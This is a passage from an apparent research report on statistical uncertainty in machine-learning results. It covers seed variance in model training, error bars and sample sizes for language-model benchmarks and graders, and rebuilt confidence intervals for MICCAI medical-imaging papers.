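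Repeating one important configuration at full size is better if the budget allows it. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studied models trained on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. Most of its results come from single runs, but it used three seeds for one 3-billion-parameter configuration. The gain in average score was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Two extra seeds were enough to support the main claim and cast doubt on a smaller one, but they do not show that the technique works in general. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran identical setups three times with smaller models and found that some setups produced a gain in one run and a loss in another.

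Repeating only the end of training takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But the three models shared their initial settings and most of their training, so completely new runs could vary far more.

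Authors can also estimate noise from copies of the model saved late in a single training run. *Signal and Noise* compared how much benchmark scores fluctuated between these copies with how much they varied between separately trained models. The fluctuation closely tracked the variation due to initial settings (R² = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and to data order (0.86). This method requires only some extra testing, so a conference could reasonably ask for it whenever authors trained a large model only once. It shows which benchmarks are noisy, but a high correlation does not mean that scores vary as much between saved copies as between separately trained models.

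Rerunning the same seed should not count as a substitute for running different seeds. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reran four settings this way and found that the training objective differed by at most 0.0029. The paper correctly describes this as a repeatability check, not a test of robustness to seeds. A rule that required only "two runs" would let less careful authors present the same check as an error bar.

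If none of these is feasible, authors can write: "We trained each model once and did not measure variation between seeds." A workable rule would require this sentence and an interval computed from the test items, and would limit the claim to the models that were trained. Where extra runs would add only a few per cent to the compute used for tuning, the conference could require them.

### Whether a requirement would favour large laboratories

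Requiring a fixed number of runs would probably hurt groups with little money. A university team that can afford one 7-billion-parameter run for $12,000 may be unable to find another $49,000 for the repeat runs. It would then have to use a smaller model or leave the topic to companies. Van der Wal and colleagues similarly limited their models to 410 million parameters so that they could afford more seeds.

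But current practice also favours laboratories that can run more experiments. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, criticised papers that train many models and report only the best. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.51. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a laboratory with 100 runs can expect to report a score about 0.67 points higher than one with five, even if their methods are equally good. The advantage shrinks if the laboratory chooses its best model on separate validation data, and it almost disappears for classifiers as stable as Jordan's. Where seeds matter, requiring authors to report the number of runs and the average score would remove much of this advantage.

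Bajgar and colleagues also point out that repeated runs compete with tuning for the same budget, and that authors may prefer tuning because reviewers reward high scores and don't ask for sound statistics. A requirement would give small groups a reason to spend some of that money on repeats. Better statistics can also reduce the number of runs needed for a reliable comparison. Agarwal and colleagues found that detecting a given improvement took far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median, and they released free software to compute it.

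An exemption for expensive experiments could instead be unfair to researchers who run cheap ones. A company that trains one huge model would only have to explain the cost, while a student with a small classifier would have to repeat the training. The rule would treat them more equally if it excused the company from the extra runs but still limited it to the narrower claim that a single run can support.

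## Language-model benchmarks and the choice of formula

In much current research, authors give an already trained language model a set of questions, grade its answers and report the percentage correct. They can estimate a standard error from one pass through the questions, without repeated training. A conference could reasonably require an error bar on every such score. But if the rule didn't specify a formula, authors would have to choose one, and the wrong formula can give an interval that is a third of the correct length or has zero length.

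### What the score is meant to estimate

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. A model's benchmark score then estimates how it would do on the whole population. When answers are marked right or wrong, the binomial formula gives the score's standard error. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, together with the number of questions.

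The score depends on which questions were drawn and on the randomness in the model's answers. Let x be the model's chance of getting a question right, σ² the variance of its score on repeated tries at one question, and K the number of answers it gives to each. Then

variance of the score = ( Var(x) + average σ²/K ) / n.

Asking each question more than once reduces only the second term. Miller works through a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. Asking every question twice lowers the variance of the mean score by a third and asking four times halves it, but more repeats can never lower it by more than two-thirds.

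Sometimes only the second term matters. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of that kind. The intervals for these two accuracies can differ greatly, as Miller's example shows when applied to a benchmark of 200 questions.

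| Answers per question | 95% interval for these 200 questions | 95% interval for all questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 5.7 points | ± 6.9 points |
| 10 | ± 1.8 points | ± 4.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ± 4.0 points |

An author who collected ten answers per question and entered n = 2,000 in the binomial formula would get ± 2.2 points, which is wrong for either purpose. An author with one answer per question cannot calculate the ± 5.7, because a single answer does not show how much the model's answers to that question vary. Most authors want to claim that a model is good at mathematics or programming in general, so they need the wider interval. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

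Authors can also make a model's answers more consistent by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. On true-or-false questions like those in the example, a temperature of zero turns a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single answer was already 1/4, so the author gains nothing and can no longer reduce the variance by asking each question again.

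### Questions that share a source

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so they are not independent observations. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data of this kind. It adds up the deviations from the average score within each group before squaring them:

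clustered standard error = √( Σ (sum of deviations in one group)² ) / n,

where the outer sum runs over the groups. If the questions in a group tend to go right or wrong together, their deviations accumulate and the standard error grows. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
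|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics, translated) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The 9,622 questions in DROP gave Miller about as much information as 1,000 independent questions would have. RACE-H is also a reading test, but the clustering of questions by passage hardly mattered there, partly because it has about three questions per passage, while DROP has about sixteen. Knowing only that a benchmark uses reading passages is therefore not enough to determine how much to widen the confidence interval.

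Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models was an early exception to the habit of printing scores alone, but Miller found mistakes in its confidence intervals. The intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because Meta did not account for questions that shared a passage. The intervals for tests with partial credit were too wide because the binomial formula assumes that every score is 0 or 1. In both cases, Meta could truthfully have answered "yes" if asked whether it reported error bars.

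The clustered formula itself fails when there are few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school-mathematics problem from a template. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates with a bootstrap raised coverage only to 85%.

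Software tasks were less alike. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 code repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of the whole set raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. When all 40 came from one repository, the bootstrap interval never contained the true score, because there was only one group to resample.

Qiu's solution is to use other data to measure the similarity within groups. If ρ is the correlation between two questions from the same group and each group has m questions, the ordinary standard error must be multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.77 for ten variants per template. Widening the intervals this way restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the sets with few templates. It worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds; coverage was only 76%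 with ten templates. For SWE-bench, public results from ten earlier submissions were enough to plan a test for a typical new system, which is a good argument for publishing results task by task.

### How many questions a comparison needs

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends the paired comparison described at the start and suggests that papers report the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. If that correlation is 0.5 and the answers involve no randomness, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

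The same quantities show in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, the number of independent questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²,

where ω² is the variance between questions of the difference in the two models' chances of success, and the other terms are the answer noise of each model. Miller's example sets ω² to 1/9 and the answer noise to zero, and finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. This is the basis for the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

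That advice is optimistic for most current models. An evaluator can remove the answer noise by using the probability the model gives to the correct option, but only if the model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first. If it reasons first and gives one answer per question, each noise term in the example is 1/6, and detecting the same 3-point difference takes about 3,900 questions. Collecting several answers to each question helps when questions are scarce. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten per question lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

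### Benchmarks with very few questions

Some of the most closely watched benchmarks are tiny because experts have to write or check every question. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) assume that scores should have error bars, but argue that the usual method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors is wrong for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. That method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution.

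To test this, they simulated benchmarks with known answers. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. It did worse on smaller sets, and so did the bootstrap. Two alternatives performed well throughout: a simple Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. With p the measured accuracy and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

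( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The normal formula calculates the standard error as if the measured accuracy were the true one. Wilson's method calculates a standard error for every possible true accuracy and keeps the accuracies for which the measured score would not be surprising. The resulting intervals differ greatly on a 15-question exam and negligibly on a big benchmark.

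| Correct answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 15 | 93% ± 13 points, or 81% to 106% | 70% to 99% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% ± 0 | 80% to 100% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues found both kinds of impossible error bar when they applied the normal formula to published results on AIME, the 15-question mathematics exam. Recht would rather read the answers to such an exam than compute an interval, but a reader who wants to know how the model would do on next year's exam needs an interval like the 70% to 99% one. A Bayesian calculation that treats all accuracies as equally plausible beforehand gives almost the same range, 70% to 98%.

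Bowyer and colleagues call the shortfall in coverage "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for an average of 92.5% instead of 95%. Ignoring that DROP's questions are grouped by passage causes a far larger error. But the average is taken over all true accuracies, and the normal interval fails mostly near 0% and 100%. Leading models often score around 95%. At that true accuracy, the binomial distribution implies that a normal interval from 100 questions contains the true value only about 88% of the time, compared with 97% for Wilson's.

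The Wilson interval applies only to independent right-or-wrong answers from one model. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, the ordinary and clustered normal intervals both contained the true value too rarely on small question sets. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. They also recommend Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons and for the F1 score, which combines a classifier's false alarms and misses and isn't an average over questions.

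The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that those methods assumed. Bowyer and colleagues therefore tried cases where the assumption was wrong, such as models that nearly always do well. The Bayesian intervals generally contained the true accuracy at least as often as those based on the normal approximation.

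### Standard errors or 95% intervals

Miller reports standard errors in tables. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) accepts them in tables but not in charts. A bar of one standard error covers the true value about 68% of the time, but people tend to read it as near certainty and conclude that one model is clearly better when two bars don't overlap. Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants developers to draw labelled 95% intervals by default, preferably with edges that fade out so that readers don't treat them as sharp limits.

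For a large benchmark, the dispute is mainly about presentation, since readers can double a labelled standard error to get roughly the margin of a 95% interval. For a small benchmark, the standard error can lose information. If a model answers 15 out of 15 questions correctly, its standard error is zero, and readers can't recover the Wilson interval of 80% to 100% from that alone. They can calculate either the standard error or the Wilson interval from the number of questions and the number of correct answers.

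Arawjo's survey of developers' charts suggests that the labelling of error bars is the more urgent problem. Google DeepMind reported accuracy with standard errors for a mathematics system. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, printed a "±" without explaining it. The research group Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. The evaluation organisation METR was the only one Arawjo found that used 95% intervals. Many developers' charts still have no error bars.

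Anthropic labeled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that readers cannot tell from this label whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. "Within problems" may also mean that Anthropic resampled only the answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the bars show the uncertainty in accuracy on that benchmark but omit the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which Miller's method was designed to include.

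### When another model grades the answers

A program can easily check exact answers, but developers often use a second language model to grade essays, explanations or conversations. The grader's mistakes shift the score and add noise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the grader by its sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects.

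Take a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If a model is right half the time, the grader will accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for a score of 60%. On 1,000 answers, the binomial interval runs from 57% to 63% and excludes the truth. A much better model that is right 90% of the time will score 84%, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. The correction is

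true accuracy ≈ (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which turns the 60% back into 50%. But someone has to estimate the grader's two error rates by comparing it with human graders, and those estimates have their own uncertainty. If people have checked 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the method of Lee and colleagues gives an interval of about plus or minus 10 points. Grading a million more answers by machine would only reduce this to about 9. In this example the authors would do better to throw away the machine grades, because human grades for 200 randomly chosen answers would give plus or minus 7 points on their own. With a grader that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of answer, the corrected interval would be about plus or minus 5 points and the machine grades would be worth having.

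The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as in the human-checked sample. If the grader is more lenient towards one model's style of writing, researchers need a separate human-checked sample for each model. The correction treats human judgement as the truth, although people often disagree about open-ended answers.

### Agents that attempt each task once

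An AI agent completes tasks by searching files, running programs or browsing the web, and a single task may take an hour and cost several dollars. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) note in *FLYAOC* that several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, reported scores without intervals or significance tests. They attribute the omission partly to cost.

The cost of repeated runs is a poor reason for leaving out every interval, because one can be computed from a single run. If an agent solves 350 of 500 tasks in one attempt each, the binomial formula gives a 95% interval of 70% ± 4 percentage points. This interval already includes the random variation in the agent's attempts, provided that the variation is independent across tasks.

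Zhang and colleagues computed intervals for their own benchmark, in which agents collect facts about 100 fruit-fly genes from nearly 17,000 papers. They resampled the genes, answered "yes" to the NeurIPS question on error bars, and explained that the intervals do not measure variation between reruns. This slightly understates what the intervals capture, because bad luck on individual genes adds to the spread between genes and so widens the interval. But one run cannot show how much of the spread is luck, or whether something such as a change to the company's model affected every task at once.

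Repeated runs are still useful for measuring an agent's reliability, since a business may care whether it completes the same task eight times out of eight. Some teams can afford them. In FLYAOC, the cheapest multi-agent setup cost about $0.40 per gene, or $40 for all 100, whereas one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $15.81 per gene. A conference could expect repeated runs of the cheap system and accept a single run of the expensive one, with an interval across tasks for both.

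### Official guidance

Government bodies have started to publish advice on these evaluations, mostly without prescribing a formula. In January 2026 NIST invited comments, due by 31 March, on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices. The draft is mainly for technical staff in organisations that evaluate AI systems, and it includes a section on analysing and reporting results.

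In July, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, still referred evaluators to the draft. It tells them to choose numbers of questions and attempts that balance statistical power against cost, and to check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. It does not cover interpreting results or evaluating agents, two of the harder problems. According to NAAIMES, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator could try to meet these broad standards with many different intervals.

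In the NIST report on statistical models, Keller and colleagues recommend considering models that estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each language model. On data from 22 language models, this approach gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. NIST's summary states that there is "no one-size-fits-all formula" and that evaluators should choose a method to suit their purpose.

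### What a conference would have to request

The table of uncertainty parameters at the start already covers the number of questions, repeated answers and the counts of disagreement between two models. For a finished language model, a conference would also have to ask for:

- the number of groups, and which questions belong to each
- the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and how many right and wrong answers people checked to estimate them
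- whether the interval is about these questions or all questions of the kind

Authors could supply most of these numbers in one file, with a row for each answer that lists its question number, group number, attempt and grade. They could leave out the questions themselves if publishing them would let future models train on the test. The human checks of the grader would go in a second file.

Writing a specific formula into the rule would be riskier. A conference that had made Miller's basic formula compulsory in November 2024 would have required zero-width intervals for perfect scores, and Bowyer and colleagues published their criticism only a few months later. If it had then switched to Wilson's formula, authors using DROP would have had to print intervals about a third of the proper length. New proposals also keep appearing. *Don't Pass@𝑘* offers a Bayesian formula for repeated answers and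 a rule against declaring a winner when intervals overlap. That rule would dismiss many real differences, for the same reason as in the re-analysis of AlterNet. A conference could instead require the file and the name of the method, and give its advice on formulas in guidance that it can revise every year.

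## Medical imaging papers and intervals rebuilt from published numbers

If a paper leaves out a confidence interval, a reader can sometimes work one out from the other numbers the paper reports. Researchers in medical imaging have tried this on a large scale with papers from MICCAI, a leading conference on computer analysis of medical images. Their results show which missing numbers a reader can do without.

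### The Dice score

Many MICCAI papers are about segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a lesion in a scan. An expert outlines the same structure by hand, and the Dice score measures how well the two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2 × (area inside both outlines) / (area inside the model's outline + area inside the expert's outline).

If the expert marked 1,000 pixels and the model marked 900, with 800 in common, the score is 1,600/1,900, or 0.84. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Authors compute the score for each test image and usually print the average.

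The binomial formula works for accuracy because each item scores either 0 or 1. Dice scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so the average does not determine the spread. An average of 0.85 could come from a model that scores 0.85 on every patient, or from one that scores 0.94 on nine patients out of ten and 0.04 on the tenth, for a standard deviation of 0.27. A hospital would want to know which model it had even if it did not need an interval.

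### What the papers reported

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, examined all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023. Two researchers read each paper independently, and others settled their disagreements. In 83% of the papers, the authors claimed to outperform the state of the art, but 55% of the papers included no assessment of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. By contrast, about a third of the supervised-learning papers in the review of NeurIPS 2017 gave them. About a fifth of the MICCAI papers gave a standard deviation, most without explaining how it was computed. Christodoulou and colleagues add that their own past papers often had the same faults.

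Journals did only slightly better, although their editors have time to ask for missing uncertainty estimates. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot, 2023) examined 133 papers on three-dimensional segmentation published in three imaging journals in 2022. Only 11 (8%) gave a confidence interval or a standard error.

### How to estimate a missing standard deviation

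Christodoulou and colleagues rebuilt the missing intervals in four steps.

1. They took the results of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition in which 19 models segmented structures in different parts of the body. Scores were available for every test image, so they could compute the mean and standard deviation for each model on each task. This gave them 189 standard deviations.
2. They plotted the standard deviations against the means and fitted a curve. With m as the mean Dice score in percent, the curve is log(SD) = 2.0310 + 0.0726m − 0.0008m².
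3. For each MICCAI paper, they put the published mean into the formula to estimate the standard deviation.
4. From this and the number of test images, they computed a 95% interval with Student's t distribution.

For a mean of 85%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 11.3 points. With 62 test images, the standard error is 1.43 points and the interval is 85% plus or minus 2.9 points.

They could rebuild intervals for 77 of the 221 papers. The median width of the intervals was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the median gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01. The margin on each side was therefore 0.015, or one and a half times the gap. They describe the interval as three times larger than the gap because they use the interval's full width. In 65% of the papers, the second-best method's average lay inside the best method's interval.

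That is only a rough check on whether the first method is better. It ignores the second method's own uncertainty, which makes it too lenient, and the fact that both methods segmented the same images, which makes it too strict. If the two methods have equal standard deviations and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 across images, these errors cancel exactly. At higher correlations, the check misses some real differences. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that whether to trust a reported average is a different question from whether to trust a ranking.

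### How much error the estimate adds

A test of the formula on new data used results from 56 earlier MICCAI competitions, covering 213 methods and 124 tasks. The true standard deviations were known, so the rebuilt intervals could be compared with the correct ones. For test sets of more than 20 images, the median difference in width was 0.0024.

A median difference close to zero shows that the formula was not badly biased, but large errors in both directions could produce the same median. The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the differences, should show how large the errors were. The paper prints it as 0.0097 to 0.0422. This can't be right, because the range has to include the median. A lost minus sign before the 0.0097 would explain it. If the 0.0422 is correct, a quarter of the rebuilt widths were off by at least 0.04, which is more than the median width for the MICCAI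 papers. (The competitions may have had smaller test sets, and therefore wider intervals.)

One of the paper's three peer reviewers also thought the validation was too thin and recommended a weak reject, partly because the submission charted predicted against true widths without a measure of fit such as R². Christodoulou and colleagues replied that they could add more numbers to the text. The other two reviewers recommended acceptance.

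El Jurdi and colleagues published means and standard deviations for four models of their own. They trained two versions of a standard segmentation network on each of two Decathlon tasks and tested them on 110 hippocampus scans and 334 brain tumour scans. As a further check, the table compares their standard deviations with those from the formula. All numbers are in percentage points, and the rebuilt values were calculated for this report.

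| Task and network | Mean Dice | True standard deviation | Standard deviation from the formula | True 95% margin | Rebuilt 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, 3D | 89.7 | 2.8 | 8.2 | ± 0.52 | ± 1.55 |
| Hippocampus, 2D | 88.2 | 3.3 | 9.1 | ± 0.61 | ± 1.72 |
| Brain tumour, 3D | 80.3 | 11.9 | 14.9 | ± 1.28 | ± 1.61 |
| Brain tumour, 2D | 77.5 | 13.1 | 17.3 | ± 1.41 | ± 1.87 |

The formula is tolerable for the tumours, but it makes the interval for the hippocampus about three times too wide. It uses one curve for many parts of the body, so it overestimates the variation for a structure that a model segments about equally well in every patient. This error could change a reader's conclusion. If a competing model scored one point below the 3D network on the hippocampus, the typical gap in MICCAI papers, its average would lie inside the rebuilt interval but well outside the true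 one.

Some of the error may come from rounding. The paper prints the last coefficient as 0.0008, which could be anything from 0.00075 to 0.00085. At a mean of 85%, this range alone allows standard deviations from about 8 to 16 points. Rounding could explain the whole discrepancy on the tumours, but on the hippocampus even the most favourable value would give nearly twice the true standard deviation. Christodoulou and colleagues released their code, so readers who want to reuse the curve don't have to rely on the printed version.

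The rebuilt intervals are therefore decent evidence about the field as a whole but poor evidence about any single paper. A reviewer who used the formula to reject a hippocampus paper could easily be wrong.

### How many claims of outperformance could be due to chance

The same group then asked how likely it was that each paper's winning method was not really better (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*). They added 126 classification papers from MICCAI 2023 to the 221 on segmentation. In both sets, more than 80% of papers claimed to outperform other methods and printed the best scores in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported the claim with a significance test.

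The group used a Bayesian calculation to estimate the probability that the second-ranked method was at least as good as the first. For segmentation, it depends on the gap between the two averages and on the standard error of the difference,

√( s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B ) / √n,

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods, r is the correlation between their scores on the same images, and n is the number of images. Papers hardly ever give r, so the group used 0.67, the median correlation between models in the Decathlon. They mostly had to estimate the standard deviations too, again from the averages.

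The classification calculation requires the share of images that both methods got right. If the two accuracies are known, this share is equivalent to the counts of images that only one method got right. The group ran five kinds of network on 12 medical tasks and found a median share of 67%.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough information | 43 of 126 | 131 of 221 |
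| Median number of test images | 500 | 62 |
| Median gap between the top two methods | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Papers with more than a 5% probability of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% probability of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

The probability cannot exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method did score higher, so 30% means the results barely favour the winner. The group estimates that to support an improvement of 0.01, a paper would need a test set at least eight times the median size for classification (about 4,000 images) and ten times for segmentation (about 620).

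The classification figures depend on a doubtful assumption about how often two models are both right. If one model is right on 93% of 500 images and another on 92%, both must be right on at least 85%, so the assumed 67% is impossible. In such cases the group substituted the nearest possible value, here 85%. This means that the two models never make a mistake on the same image, which is unlikely because some scans are hard for every model. Under this assumption, the probability of a false claim is about 28%. If both models were wrong on the same 25 images, it would be about 16%.

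The group repeated the analysis with shares of 47% and 83% and found that its conclusions held. But for the pair in the example, both values are also impossible and lead back to 85%, so this check could not have revealed the problem. Since 16% is still well above 5%, the finding that most classification papers lack strong evidence probably holds, but the 58% may well be too high. The 86% also comes from only 43 papers, which gives a Wilson interval of 73% to 93% if they are treated as a sample of similar work.

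Outsiders cannot check the verdict on any one paper because the group withheld the data to protect the authors' reputations. Readers could have done the calculation if the papers had reported the missing numbers.

### Which numbers a rule should require

To rebuild the intervals, the 2024 study needed each paper's average Dice score and number of test images, which many papers already report. It excluded papers that omitted either number or showed their results only in charts. It also excluded papers with no separate validation data, because their authors might have picked the best model by its score on the test images. Steinbach and colleagues proposed a rule that would make authors state the number of test items. A rule like that would have let the study include some of the excluded papers, but for segmentation, readers would still have had to guess the standard deviation.

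Authors can easily supply the standard deviation, because their software scores every image before averaging. The rule would have to specify the standard deviation across test images. In the 2025 analysis, Christodoulou and colleagues found that only five segmentation papers, and none of the classification papers, gave a standard deviation from an independent test set. The other reported standard deviations described the spread across parts of the training data or across training settings, or the method was unclear. A reader who used one of these to calculate a standard error would get a precise-looking interval for the wrong quantity.

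To compare two segmentation methods, readers also need the standard deviation of the image-by-image differences in score. With it, they don't need each method's standard deviation or the correlation between the two methods' scores. A conference could obtain it by asking for a file of per-image scores, as for language-model benchmarks. The median segmentation paper has 62 test images, so its file would need only 62 rows and no scans.

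### Which intervals can be trusted on small test sets

Once authors have the scores, they still have to choose how to compute the interval. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested the common methods on 12 segmentation tasks and 12 classification tasks, with 19 trained models for each task. For each of the 456 combinations, they fitted a smooth distribution to the real results and treated it as the truth. They then drew up to 10,000 artificial test sets of each size from it, computed an interval from each set and counted how often the intervals contained the true value.

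For the average Dice score, the choice of interval method mattered mainly for very small test sets. With ten images, 95% intervals based on Student's t distribution contained the true average 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals did so 88% to 89% of the time. From about 50 images, the difference was small. The median segmentation paper had 62, so for such a paper, reporting an interval at all matters more than choosing between these methods. El Jurdi and colleagues had also found that the simple formula and the bootstrap gave nearly the same intervals, and their bootstrap took about half a second on a laptop.

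Intervals for other scores were less reliable. The study compared three versions of the bootstrap. One called BCa, which corrects for lopsided distributions, was often the most accurate for averages, but its coverage for medians was very poor and got worse as the test set grew. BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used library, so an author who reports a median with "bootstrap 95% intervals" may have used it without knowing. The plain bootstrap described at the start was the most dependable overall, but the Wilson interval was better for accuracy on fewer than about 25 images.

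The intervals were least reliable for rare diseases. In one task, only 2% of the images belonged to the rarer of two classes. For one model, the intervals for balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, contained the true value only 8% of the time. A random sample of 50 images from such a population has no example of the rare class about 36% of the time, and no formula can make up for the missing examples. Medical papers should therefore have to report the number of test images in each class as well as the total.

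The number of images needed for a given interval width also varied widely. An interval 0.1 wide typically required about 50 images for segmentation and 250 for classification. A width of 0.05 required about 250 images for the average Dice score and about 1,000 for balanced accuracy. But a quarter of the segmentation combinations reached 0.05 with fewer than 50 images. A conference that set one minimum size for all test sets would therefore reject some precise results and accept many imprecise ones.

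André and colleagues turned their results into a decision tree that leads an author to a recommended method based on the type of task, the way the score combines classes, the score itself and the number of images, in that order. They rated a method safe if it had at least 92% coverage in the typical case and at least 90% near the bottom of the range. A method that met only the first condition got a warning, and one that failed the first was rated unsuitable. They then merged branches to keep the tree short, but never upgraded a warning to safe. For some combinations, they found no suitable method.

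The tree would be useful as guidance, but its authors do not consider it a complete standard. It assumes that images are independent, but medical test sets often contain several images of the same patient, which causes the same problem as benchmark questions that share a passage. All the segmentation results come from the Decathlon, so results might differ for other organs or scanners.

### What MICCAI asks of reviewers

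MICCAI was asking for confidence intervals before any of these studies appeared. Its 2022 reviewer guidelines include the question "Are performance measures reported with confidence intervals?" and another on whether the authors had done a proper significance analysis. MICCAI also told reviewers to consider the authors' answers to a reproducibility checklist, whose 2021 version called for a measure of variation, such as error bars, beside each average. Only one of the 221 segmentation papers accepted in 2023 had confidence intervals, so the question and the checklist evidently did little.

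The wording has since become broader. The 2025 guidelines include questions on whether authors report performance "with measures of uncertainty or confidence (e.g., error bars, standard deviations, etc.)" and whether they have done a proper statistical analysis, with p-values as an example. They no longer mention the checklist. The 2026 guidelines use almost the same wording for both questions. The new version is easier to satisfy because a standard deviation across training runs now counts, and the guidelines no longer name an interval for the test images. A better question would be whether the paper gives the number of test images and the standard deviation across them.

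Reviewers may also hesitate to ask for additions, because the guidelines discourage requests for substantial expansions and explain that the conference cannot ensure that authors make changes. A column of standard deviations would be a small addition, but reviewers cannot insist on one. *Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (MIDL), a smaller conference, is even less strict. It asks authors to fill in a checklist, but its *Reproducibility guidelines* state that ignoring the checklist will not affect the reviews.

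André and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies seeking approval for medical devices that use AI. Researchers can therefore publish a model at MICCAI with only its average performance, but its developers will need a confidence interval if they want hospitals to use it.

According to MICCAI's *Area Chair Orientation* (2026), the conference received about 4,601 full submissions that year, a quarter more than in 2025, and screened them before review for anonymity, page length and template problems. It did not check their statistics, but the same screening could catch a results table that omits standard deviations or the number of test images.

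## Proposals to regulate claims or correct papers after publication

A conference that does not want to require error bars could instead act against exaggerated results by restricting the wording of claims or by publishing corrections after a paper is out.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

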